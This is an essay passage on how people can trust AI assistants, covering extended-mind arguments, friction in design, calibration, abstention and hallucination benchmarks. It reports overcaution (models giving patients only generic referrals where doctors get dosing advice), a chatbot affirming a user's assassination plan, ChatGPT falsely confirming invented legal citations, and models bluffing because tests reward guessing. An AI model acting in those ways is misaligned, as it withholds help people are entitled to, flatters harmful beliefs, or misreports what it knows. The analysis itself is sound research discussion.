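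If Smart and colleagues are right, Wheeler can keep his advice without the corollary. The advice was based on the harm that unnoticed classifications can do, and that harm doesn't depend on where the mind ends. Designers could make an assistant noticeable and still hope to extend people's minds with it.

If Naeem is right, the corollary fails in its simple form and the advice looks too weak, because people can notice an assistant and still accept whatever it tells them. To get what Wheeler wants, a designer has to make users assess the answers as well as notice the assistant.

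Assessing every answer would still conflict with automatic endorsement. Smart and colleagues suggest that philosophers took transparency seriously because people who don't notice a tool are unlikely to question it. If Otto regularly doubted his notebook, he might read "53rd Street" and walk somewhere else, so we could no longer infer his beliefs from the entry. Occasional doubt need not have this effect, since on one view extension depends on how a person tends to use a tool. In Naeem's comparison, someone can be disposed to cycle to work even if she sometimes takes the bus.

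### What a visible aid gives up

If Ruth's assistant remains a tool that she notices and questions, she loses some speed and may also lose a claim to special protection. Clowes and colleagues report Carter and Palermos's suggestion that deliberately destroying a phone that has become part of someone's mind could be as wrong as a neurological assault. Similarly, if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, an intruder who changed "53rd Street" to "43rd Street" in it while Otto slept would have altered one of his beliefs. If the notebook is only an aid, the intruder has tampered with Otto's property and deceived him.

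This loss is smaller than it sounds. Defenders of embedded cognition point out that the law already protects property, and the stronger protection also causes problems. Clowes and colleagues imagine a basketball statistics app with a bug. A strict ban on altering people's extended minds without their consent would stop the developer from correcting the figures without asking, even though users would want that. A cloud company that wanted to leave its customers' extended minds alone would also have to find out which files were part of them, and it could do so only by monitoring how customers used their files.

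An assistant's design may also affect users' credit for their work and their sense of identity. Clowes and colleagues describe Anna, an architect who works out her designs with software. They think the designs are her achievement, and that losing access to the software could damage her sense of who she is. But software that she notices as she works doesn't threaten her credit or her identity. An architect who questions her software's output deserves at least as much credit for the building as one who never notices the software.

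Losing the ability to act well at all would be more serious. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) imagine devices that make people more capable of moral responsibility. Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often upsets them without knowing it. A helmet that detects emotion in faces, movements and voices lets him take their feelings into account. If a designer made Riku check every reading against his own impression, the helmet would be of little use, because that is what he lacks.

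Another of their examples suggests that a device can provide this kind of benefit even when the user notices it. Ilari is a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when anxiety overwhelms him. His smartwatch detects the physical signs early, then buzzes and reminds him to take calming steps. He gains self-control because the watch interrupts him, although he presumably acts on its warnings without demanding proof. These are thought experiments and can't show how such devices would perform, but they illustrate that a user can notice a device without questioning it, and only the questioning would hurt Riku.

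Telakivi and colleagues also describe devices that damage people's agency. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes supplies vivid memories of events that never happened, and he begins to base moral decisions on them. They consider following Wheeler and treating such devices as aids outside the mind, but doubt that this would settle much. They cite Clowes and colleagues for the view that the biggest questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same either way. But Clowes and colleagues say only that some concerns remain, and their recruitment case suggests that blame, at least, may depend on where the mind ends.

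Still, classifying Jari's enhancer as a tool rather than part of his mind would not make his false memories any less convincing. He needs some way to tell them from real ones, such as a mark on whatever the device supplied. Wheeler's proposal could provide this because it is about design.

### An assistant that objects

Wheeler sees a place for technology that interrogates people and makes them uncomfortable, but only a small one. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, wants much more of it. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (Sarkar, 2024) proposes that AI should act as a "provocateur" as well as an assistant. A provocateur questions your report instead of writing it. It asks where the argument is weak, what you have assumed, what someone who disagreed would say, and whether the report is worth writing.

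His central example is an exchange from a study of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A professor of American history asked how we should evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot replied that, by general consensus, Jefferson was a complex and contradictory figure who championed democracy and also owned hundreds of slaves. Nothing in the reply is obviously false. The professor knew to ask whose consensus this was, what sources it drew on and which other accounts exist, but many other readers would not.

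Sarkar's argument therefore differs from Wheeler's. Wheeler fears classifications that users would reject if they noticed them, so a sufficiently reliable assistant would remove much of his concern. It wouldn't remove Sarkar's, because evaluating Jefferson is a matter of judgment and may have no correct answer. People who accept a ready-made verdict on such a question have let the assistant judge for them, even if the verdict is sensible. Sarkar regards making AI more accurate as a useful but separate project, and explains in a footnote that he discusses accuracy in the article only because peer review required it.

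Sarkar thinks the problem is growing because AI is changing office work. People write less of the text or code themselves and spend more time deciding what to ask for, whether the result is good and how to use it. Those decisions depend on critical thinking, and he wants the software to support it.

The argument applies to only some of Ruth's questions. Her question about her dose has a right answer, so a counterargument wouldn't help her. But if she asks whether to have a knee operation that would probably ease her pain but require months of recovery, the right choice depends partly on what she cares about, which the assistant can't look up. It could help by asking what she hopes to be able to do afterwards, or by explaining why some people in her position decide against surgery. If it simply recommended the operation, she shouldn't trust that advice without question, even if the assistant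 had an excellent record on medical facts.

Sarkar's evidence comes mostly from education. Software that periodically asked students questions, such as what image they had formed from a text, produced lasting improvements in their reading comprehension. Other programs had students break arguments down into claims, data and the links between them, which helped them write essays that contained more argument. Sarkar warns that these results may not carry over to professional work, where people's needs and constraints are very different. Someone preparing a spreadsheet at work, for example, mostly wants to finish it rather than learn from it. Experiments are needed to find out whether this kind of friction improves adults' decisions.

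One objection is that constant questioning would exhaust users. Sarkar concedes that a "constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users", and UX Magazine's *the power of designing for pushback* makes the same point about too much resistance. Nguyen's argument about limited attention also applies. In response, Sarkar proposes moving away from chat, towards tools such as a word processor that maps the writer's arguments or a spreadsheet that helps users spell out the assumptions behind a formula. He leaves open how many provocations to show, of what kind and how often.

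Part of the complaint assumes that paying attention always takes effort, which Andrada questions. She cites research suggesting that people can concentrate hard on games, crafts and sports without feeling strain. A good objection to an essay you care about might hold your attention as easily, but a nightly prompt to reconsider your blood thinner would not, and people would soon learn to dismiss it.

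Challenges can also steer people, which is a less obvious problem. An assistant that offers Ruth one objection to the operation has chosen it from many, and she will probably think about that one more than the others. Sarkar even suggests that the system could point out readers' biases about nationalism and slavery, which would require it to work from some view of what an unbiased reader would think. He also cites evidence that tools for spotting misinformation can significantly change what people believe. He counts this as a success, and it may well be one, but a company with a worse purpose could use the same power.

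Of the characters Telakivi and colleagues invented, Reko comes closest to this danger. He uses a cognitive assistant that constantly prompts him about his schedule, his messages and which tasks to give up. Nothing about it is hidden, and at first it helps. After a while he feels his choices come from the device, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he no longer has full control of them. The parallel isn't exact, because his assistant makes suggestions rather than objections, but his case shows how a person could lose control to prompts he always notices.

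Sarkar can say that an open challenge is at least better than muzak, because a person can argue with an objection she has seen. But she can't argue with the assistant's selection, since she never sees the objections it left out. His proposed map of the evidence for and against a claim would reduce this problem, as would letting users choose when they want a challenge and to which side. Neither would ensure that the objections are correct. Sarkar himself calls AI provocations fallible, and Ruth may be no better at judging an objection than at judging an answer. If the assistant raised a mistaken doubt about her dose and she accepted it without question, a feature meant to make her think could lead her to give up a true belief.

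## The case for trust that breaks when something is wrong

If Ruth could use her assistant without a second thought and still notice when it went wrong, she would not have to choose between accepting every answer and examining every one. Naeem and Hauser think people can learn to rely on AI in this way. They complain that Wheeler never explained how to find his sweet spot between transparency and intrusion, and they try to explain it themselves.

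### EarSpeak

The main example is a hypothetical device called EarSpeak, which recognises objects and names them through an earpiece. Saira, who is blind, at first found the stream of words overwhelming and had to pause to connect them to the room around her. After a year, she no longer notices the words. If you asked her what was in front of her, she would simply say a door.

Naeem and Hauser admit that this may be impossible, because nobody yet knows how much understanding speech depends on paying attention to it. Their argument would work equally well with a device that used touch, but an assistant that works only in words can't switch to touch. This difficulty matters less than it seems, because people can stop questioning an assistant they still notice.

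Naeem and Hauser argue that people seldom get used to a plainly unreliable tool, so they seldom accept its errors without noticing. Suppose an early version of EarSpeak did not announce closed doors, so its users kept walking into them and many went back to checking with their canes. One user, Amna, could never tell whether silence meant a clear path. She had to concentrate on both the device and her surroundings all the time, and she eventually returned it.

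Amna found out about the fault by bumping into doors. If Ruth's assistant wrongly tells her that the painkiller is safe, she may notice nothing, or bruise more easily and blame her age. The argument therefore covers only faults that users feel soon and can trace to the tool, which leaves out many of an assistant's faults. Naeem and Hauser acknowledge that the argument is also weaker if Smart and colleagues are right that a tool can become part of the mind while its user still notices it.

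A tool with a known weakness can still be useful to someone who learns to work around it. Suppose Amna can't return EarSpeak after all, so she decides to believe it when it names something and to conclude nothing when it is silent. This takes effort at first, but eventually she uses the device as smoothly as Saira does. EarSpeak still misses as many doors as before, but Amna's way of using it is now reliable, and Naeem and Hauser insist that this is the reliability that matters. Ruth could similarly believe whatever her assistant has on record from her doctor and treat anything it generates as a suggestion, as long as the screen showed her which was which.

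Rules like Amna's depend on a pattern in the tool's errors. If EarSpeak missed one table in a hundred, called tables desks or failed at random, she would have nothing to base a rule on. Naeem and Hauser accept that people may then rely on an unreliable tool without realising it.

Even so, people can start noticing a tool again when it fails. If Saira is standing in her kitchen, where she knows there is a table, and EarSpeak is silent, she realises that something is wrong with it. Naeem and Hauser compare this with glimpsing a lion in a dark city street. You know it can't be a lion, so you dismiss the idea and realise that your eyes may fail you in bad light. Saira is a computer engineer, so she can also study EarSpeak's code. She could use EarSpeak to read the results of her tests on it, though the fault might then distort those results.

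### Two kinds of integration

When Saira notices the missing table, she benefits from what Naeem and Hauser call epistemic integration. They take the idea from epistemologists such as John Greco, who ask how a new way of forming beliefs becomes one that a person can use responsibly. Philosophers of mind have also used "integration" for the joining of a person and a tool into a single thinking system. Carter and Kallestrup separated these two senses, and Naeem and Hauser follow them. A process is metaphysically integrated if it has become part of the person's thinking. It is epistemically integrated if it produces far more true beliefs than false ones and the person is in a position to notice if it stops doing so. In these terms, Wheeler fears that people will integrate AI metaphysically without integrating it epistemically.

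Saira doesn't need to test EarSpeak, or even think about it, so long as she would realise if it began to fail. This condition keeps most of the convenience of seamless use, but it also means that good results alone don't satisfy Naeem and Hauser. Pritchard once suggested that a process could become integrated more or less by producing true beliefs for long enough. They set this version aside because its user would have developed no sensitivity to a later failure. A defender of seamless assistants might prefer it because it doesn't require that sensitivity and needs little more than an assistant that is reliable and stays so.

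Naeem and Hauser describe two routes to epistemic integration. On the reflective route, Saira learns why EarSpeak works. She studies its training data, follows engineers' blogs and reads about updates, so she knows in which conditions to expect trouble. On the non-reflective route, she uses EarSpeak a great deal. The beliefs she forms with it have to fit with her other beliefs, and she uses them to form more. Eventually, a failure would cause enough conflict among her beliefs to alert her. This route usually takes longer, and until then she has no defence against the device's mistakes.

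The reflective route is better but harder to follow with AI, because even the engineers who train a neural network may not know why it is reliable. Naeem and Hauser reply that people can still learn from experts or from a system's track record that it is reliable.

Neither route requires people to question every answer, though some philosophers recommend roughly that for information found online. Schwengerer, in *Online Intellectual Virtues and the Extended Mind*, imagines Gotto, a museum worker with a poor memory who looks up historical events on his phone and repeats whatever the first websites say. Gotto meets the trust-and-glue conditions much as Otto does, but Schwengerer thinks he is neither careful nor intellectually autonomous, because he doesn't try to judge whether his sources are right. Smart and Clowes (2021), in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*, suggest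 that someone like Gotto could examine a source when he starts using it, and so learn when he is justified in accepting its contents automatically.

Updates are a problem here too, as Smart and Clowes recognise. The philosopher Michael Lynch had reported that Google answered "What happened to the dinosaurs?" with a creationist passage. When Smart and Clowes asked it again in October 2020, they got the standard account of an extinction 65.5 million years ago. The source had improved, but it could equally have got worse. Epistemic integration handles such changes better than an early test does, provided Gotto really would notice them.

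### Defeaters

Whether he would notice depends largely on what he already knows. A defeater is information that gives a person reason to drop a belief, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. Naeem and Hauser give the example of a cardiologist who has used a surgical AI for years. One day it suggests cutting an important vein in the heart, and she comes to believe she should. But her training and experience have taught her to handle that vein with great care, so she suspects a fault and traces it to the AI.

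An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the source of a belief is unreliable. If a calculator's display flickers, you have reason to distrust the result even if you don't know the right answer.

Experts have plenty of rebutting defeaters in their own fields. Faiza, who asks a chatbot where deep-sea creatures get their energy, has only what Naeem and Hauser call ballpark knowledge. She knows the deep sea is completely dark, so she would reject the answer that the creatures get their energy directly from the sun. A child who has learned to estimate can catch a calculator's largest errors in the same way. But if the chatbot wrongly said that the creatures live by eating certain rocks, Faiza would probably believe it.

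Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that in March 2023, ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1802. Anyone who knows roughly when Leonardo da Vinci lived would catch that error, but far fewer people would object to 1523, although he was dead by then. Developers can also catch obvious errors most easily, so as models improve, a larger share of the errors that reach users may be plausible ones.

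The cardiologist example is also a little too convenient, because we know from the start that the AI is wrong. If it had instead found a safe procedure that her training didn't cover, she would have experienced the same conflict and might have blamed the AI just as quickly. When she has a rebutting defeater, she knows that two of her beliefs can't both be true, but she needs something more to decide which to give up. The conflict is a good reason to stop and check which one is wrong, but a much weaker reason to reject the AI's suggestion, especially if the AI has a better record than she does.

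The knowledge a user needs to notice a tool's errors may also depend on the tool. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and doesn't question its instructions as long as everything seems to be going well. She gets around the city very well with the app but could barely navigate without it. She would surely notice if it sent her into a river, but she might not notice if it began choosing routes ten minutes longer than necessary, because she knows the city only through the app.

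### Advice for designers

Naeem and Hauser turn this account into advice for developers and policymakers:

- Make systems reliable in the first place. They think many companies neglect this in their hurry to release products.
- State confidence. EarSpeak could say how sure it is of each object, so that users can learn which of its reports to believe.
- Fail conspicuously. A device with a fault should interrupt its user rather than carry on with its best guess.
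- Give expert systems to experts, who have the knowledge to catch errors, and keep training people to be experts.
- Disclose how systems work, including the training data and the algorithm, and teach the public enough about AI to recognise signs of failure.
- If a system is prone to a large enough number of subtle errors, keep it noticeable while people use it.

Designers who follow the advice to fail conspicuously give up some performance. Naeem and Hauser suggest that an EarSpeak that shut down at the first sign of trouble might be at least as good as one that kept guessing with some of its functions broken, because a shutdown jolts the user into paying attention. But when EarSpeak missed a door, it was silent, and Amna couldn't distinguish this from a clear path, so a device that shuts down has to announce that it has done so.

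For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is declining to answer, and people can misread that too. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes AVA-AI, an assistant for policy and development research that answers from a selected collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, AVA-AI declined between 40% and 70% of the time, and users concluded that it couldn't do much. Once the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, the rate fell below 10%, and users could then take a refusal as a warning that the evidence was too weak.

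The reason for a refusal can also be unclear. Karnatak and colleagues discuss IatroBench, a test of medical answers that presents the same clinical case sometimes as a patient's question and sometimes as a doctor's. Across five models, the doctor's version got more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got only a generic referral. A patient can't tell from such a reply whether the assistant lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

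This also shows a drawback of reserving expert systems for experts. The rule protects people who couldn't catch the system's errors, but some of them can't reach an expert either. If Ruth's pharmacy is closed, an assistant that will discuss painkillers only with pharmacists leaves her to guess.

### Errors that sound right

Naeem and Hauser concede that much of this advice fits language models badly. They consider chatbots difficult to integrate epistemically because the general public can't know about every subject a chatbot covers. They recommend ballpark knowledge but think it will rarely be enough. Heersmink and colleagues similarly think that people struggle to match their trust to a model's trustworthiness when its workings are hidden and they easily stop noticing it in use.

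The non-reflective route also weakens as people rely more on an assistant. A person's existing beliefs are a useful check on a tool because most of them came from other sources. Someone who asks an assistant about everything gradually loses that independent check. If Faiza has learned from a chatbot that deep-sea creatures eat rocks and later asks it which rocks, a false answer will fit what she already believes.

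*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler 2025) argues that an AI system's errors can become embedded in the thinking a person does with it, and that chatbots can also affirm and elaborate a person's existing false beliefs. The paper's most extreme example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot in 2021 that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. It assured him that his plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail had a clinical diagnosis of delusional thinking, so his case is weak evidence of how often ordinary users come to harm. But people who rely on conflict to reveal their errors will have trouble noticing them if the assistant tends to agree with whatever they believe.

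People can also have an undercutting defeater and fail to make good use of it. The lawyers who filed invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* were clearly warned when others questioned whether the cases existed. As Karnatak and colleagues recount, one of the lawyers then asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. He could have checked a law library or a legal database instead of the source he had reason to doubt.

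Errors can be hard to catch even for experts. Karnatak and colleagues cite Magesh and colleagues (2025), who tested three AI legal research tools and found false or unsupported claims in the answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some answers cited sources that didn't exist, which a lawyer can discover by looking them up. Others cited a real case that didn't support the claim. To discover that, the lawyer has to read the case, work out whether the passage is binding and check that it is still good law. The percentages apply only to the versions tested, but real cases that don't support the claim will be hard to spot in any version.

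Naeem and Hauser don't expect individuals to catch every mistake. They discuss how stickers or other small changes could make a computer vision system mistake a stop sign for a right-of-way sign. A driver approaching a junction has no particular reason to expect one sign rather than the other, so the mistake doesn't conflict with anything she believes. They answer that laws should forbid tampering with signs, as they already do to protect human drivers, and that a process can be reliable without being infallible. This is a sensible reply to deliberate attacks, but a law against tampering doesn't help when a model invents a case without any interference.

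A fair part of the position survives. People can rely on AI without constant scrutiny when they would notice its errors, as experts may in their own fields. Ruth might notice some errors in her dose. If her tablets are five milligrams each and the assistant says fifty, she would have to swallow ten of them and would probably stop to think. If it says ten milligrams, she might take two. She has no expectations about the painkiller, so a wrong answer about it would not surprise her.

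For systems with many subtle errors, though, Naeem and Hauser give much the same advice as Wheeler. They don't say how many errors are too many, but a general assistant that answers questions on subjects its users don't know seems likely to have too many. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) takes the stricter view that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended", because automatic endorsement is the main way teams of people and AI fail.

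Better models could make so few subtle errors that they would no longer need to stay noticeable. Faiza would still lack epistemic integration, because she would be relying on an excellent source without being able to tell if it deteriorated. Naeem and Hauser set out to improve on that situation, which advocates of seamless trust accept.

Someone who has no reason of her own to doubt an answer might get one from a second system. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) points out that two apparently reliable models may give different answers and leave the user to resolve the conflict. Even an unresolved contradiction would help Faiza, because she would know that at least one answer is wrong. An assistant could also compare answers in the background and interrupt her only when it found a contradiction. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence that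 they are right, since models trained on much the same text may share mistakes.

### Calibrated friction

A background comparison shifts the work of noticing problems from the user to the software. Karnatak and colleagues propose a general version, which they call calibrated friction. If an answer has strong evidence, low uncertainty and minor consequences, the user should be able to continue mostly uninterrupted. If the evidence is weak or conflicting, or the consequences are serious, the interface should make her stop. It might mark a doubtful claim, ask her to inspect a source, point out that sources disagree or require her to confirm before she acts.

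Their argument covers what designers are entitled to do as well as what works. They think designers are justified in adding friction only in proportion to a real risk in relying on the answer, and not merely to nudge people's behaviour. Too little friction lets people accept answers they should have checked, while too much is paternalistic because it hinders reliance that may be justified.

Stakes play only a small part in Naeem and Hauser's account, which depends on whether a process is reliable and whether the user would notice if it weren't. Adding stakes makes sense, but a designer has to combine them with the chance of error. A mistake about either of Ruth's questions could put her in hospital. If high stakes alone triggered an interruption, she would again get the nightly prompt that people soon learn to dismiss. Suppose her stored record is wrong once in 10,000 times and a generated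 answer about drug interactions is wrong once in 100. If the harm would be equal, relying on the painkiller answer is a hundred times as risky. A proportionate design would interrupt her before she relied on that answer, but usually not when she asked about her dose.

Stopping Ruth helps only if she then looks at something informative. Karnatak and colleagues distinguish between uninformed deference, in which people accept an answer because that is easiest, and informed deference, in which reliable signals give them good grounds to accept it. In misinformed deference, people pay attention to signals of reliability, but the signals are misleading. Slowing people down can help with uninformed deference, but it may do nothing for misinformed deference, because these people are already paying attention. It can also make matters worse. If the assistant stops Ruth to show her that it is 95% confident,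 and that figure has little to do with its accuracy, she may end up surer of a wrong answer than if it hadn't interrupted her.

Calibrated friction therefore needs a reliable trigger. Karnatak and colleagues warn against using the model's stated confidence as that trigger, because it is often near certainty whether or not the answer is right. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* reports that high confidence usually goes with correct answers, although the ratings are too high overall. The same problem affects Naeem and Hauser's suggestion that EarSpeak should say how sure it is, because users can't learn which reports to believe from confidence figures that don't track accuracy.

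Karnatak and colleagues would rather base the trigger on the quality of the retrieved documents, on whether sources agree, or on semantic uncertainty, which is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times. All three can miss errors. A good document may not support the sentence that cites it, sources may agree because they copied one another, and a model that makes the same mistake every time shows no semantic uncertainty.

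A missed error does more damage in an assistant that sometimes warns users than in one that never does, because users will take the absence of a warning as evidence that an answer is right. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, and the trigger flags 8 of those along with 9 of the 90 correct ones. Only 2 of the 83 unflagged answers are wrong, so Ruth has good reason to relax when she sees no warning. Now suppose the trigger flags one answer in ten at random. On average, 9 of the 90 unflagged answers will be wrong, which is the same error rate as with no trigger at all. But Ruth knows that her assistant sometimes warns her, so she may still take the lack of a warning as a sign that the painkiller is safe. Amna soon learned not to rely on EarSpeak's silence in this way, because she kept walking into doors.

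## Whether calibration, abstention and memory can earn unquestioning trust

Ruth can't safely learn how far to trust her assistant by trial and error, as Amna did. If she is to accept its answers without question, it has to deserve that trust before she starts using it. Its confidence would have to match its accuracy, and it would have to decline to answer when its confidence was too low and keep what she told it intact between conversations.

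### Ten answers

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose Ruth's assistant answers ten questions, each with 80% confidence. If eight answers are right, its confidence matches its accuracy on those questions. If only five are right, it was overconfident on them, and if all ten are right, it was underconfident. Ten questions are too few to judge its calibration in general, because an assistant that is right 80% of the time would get exactly eight right in only about 30% of such tests. Testers need hundreds of questions or more.

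*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration with a weather forecaster, an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they predict a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster who says 30% every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

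The same is true of assistants. A second assistant might give Ruth the same ten answers, eight of them right, but with 100% confidence in five, all of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, three of which are right. Both assistants are calibrated and equally accurate, but only the second one's confidence levels show her which answers to check. Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination. An assistant might also look calibrated on average while being overconfident about drug interactions and underconfident about train times, so Ruth could still trust its answers about drugs too much.

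Language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. If a model regularly gave its likelier outputs too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the excess. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after later reinforcement learning.

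Calibration doesn't stop a model from making things up. If the training text says little or nothing about someone's birthday, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, and if it has to produce one, it will probably be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

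They don't think such errors are inevitable. A program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything. The assistant could handle Ruth's question about her dose in almost the same way, because it either has a record of the dose or doesn't. It could do the same with her painkiller question if the developer connected it to a database of drug interactions that covered both drugs. An assistant that answers from its training needs some other way to determine when to say "I don't know".

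### When an answer is worth giving

Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer a test question only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. Under their scoring rule, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, points from answering. At 60% confidence it loses 0.6 points on average, at 75% it breaks even, and at 90% it gains 0.6. The same calculation works for any threshold, so answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

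Under this rule, Ruth's two assistants are no longer equal. The first is 80% confident of everything, so it answers all ten questions and scores 8 − 6 = 2. The second answers the five it is certain of, declines the rest and scores 5.

Ordinary accuracy scoring sets *t* at zero. A wrong answer loses no points, so even a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare a model that never invents anything with one that is identical except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. The second gets the higher score. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth gave partial credit, but perhaps less than for a passable answer containing an invention. Developers who compete on such tests therefore have a reason to build models that bluff, as students do in exams without negative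 marking.

Guessing raises scores on most tests, but that doesn't show how much of today's confident guessing comes from developers chasing scores. Models ranked on the same leaderboards differ greatly in how often they guess.

The proposal puts the penalty for wrong answers into the main tests that developers already care about, because those tests easily outweigh a separate test of hallucination. It also states the threshold in the question. Earlier penalties mostly lacked both features. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers freely does best when errors are penalized lightly, and a cautious one does best when they are penalized heavily. Stating the threshold lets one model do well at every level by answering more freely at 0.5 than at 0.9. Testers can check whether it does so by comparing its right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking it for a percentage.

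Abstention matters more to the case for seamless trust than calibration does. When an assistant tells Ruth it is 70% sure, she still has to decide whether to rely on the answer, which is what an advocate of scrutiny wants. An assistant that answers only above a high confidence threshold makes that decision for her, and its refusals are a form of the conspicuous failure that Naeem and Hauser recommend.

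Someone still has to decide how confident an assistant must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it is likely to do, but they consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the use and the user. The decision is easier for a developer building an assistant for medication. If a wrong answer about a painkiller would be 99 times as bad as a right one would be good, both compared with ringing the pharmacist, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. For a question about a film, 50% confidence might be enough.

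The rule is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It treats all errors as equally bad, so telling Ruth to take six milligrams instead of five is penalized as heavily as telling her to take fifty. It also counts a long answer as wrong if any part of it is false.

### What the models score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that comes close to this rule. The test, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and business. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer, which matches Kalai's rule with *t* at 0.5.

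On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early November 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were added, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score. Artificial Analysis publishes enough figures to work out the other results, including what each model would have scored under harsher penalties.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
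|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or only partly answered | about 10% | about 37% |
| Score with no penalty (*t* = 0) | 68 | about 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (*t* = 0.5) | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (*t* = 0.75) | about 2 | about 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 (*t* = 0.9) | about −130 | about 18 |

Fable 5.1 has clearly higher overall accuracy, but when it gave a full answer it was wrong about one time in four, compared with one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. That error rate matters more than overall accuracy to someone who will believe whatever the assistant says. The last two rows are a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have declined to answer more often if it had been told about the 9-point penalty for errors.

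The published "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it leaves out right answers. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. Fable 5.1's rate works out at nearly 70%, although most of its answers were right. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which means it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. A model can keep its errors down by answering few questions, but users may then give up on it, as they did with AVA-AI when it declined half their questions.

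Models have improved at this. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the lowest hallucination rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. The questions have changed since then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the revision removed questions that had become too easy. The incentives have also shifted slightly towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives 10% of the weight in its main index of model capability to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination.

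None of this gives the error rate for Ruth's questions. The test uses hard questions, so it overstates how often a model would be wrong about common drugs. It also measures recall, so an assistant that can look things up should do better. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucination but point out that a model trained to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

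But people ask assistants for much more than facts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Such work also takes many steps, so errors can compound.

### Getting it right every time

People who trust their memory expect it to give the same answer each time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested whether models are equally consistent. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording,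 objects or layout.

The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to succeed on every repeated attempt and every variation in a family, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 92.4%. All five reached 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they could do the tasks but didn't do them every time.

Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random gets four tries in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is a better guide for someone who asks repeatedly, though it doesn't necessarily reveal a new defect. If Ruth asked about her dose every evening and the assistant was right 97% of the time, she would get about eleven wrong answers a year.

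Her real figure should be much better than that, because the exam doesn't test reading out a stored record. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong at least once in four tries. Their results show that models still fail on easy questions and that a single try misses many of these failures, but not how common the failures are in everyday use.

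They do suggest that Ruth should avoid photographing a pill bottle and asking the assistant to read it, because she may be using the assistant where it is weakest. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) found a similar weakness with scientific images, which are far harder. The best model was right in all three runs on only 103 of 161 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol and did about equally well, so an inspection that looks long and careful is weak evidence that the answer is right.

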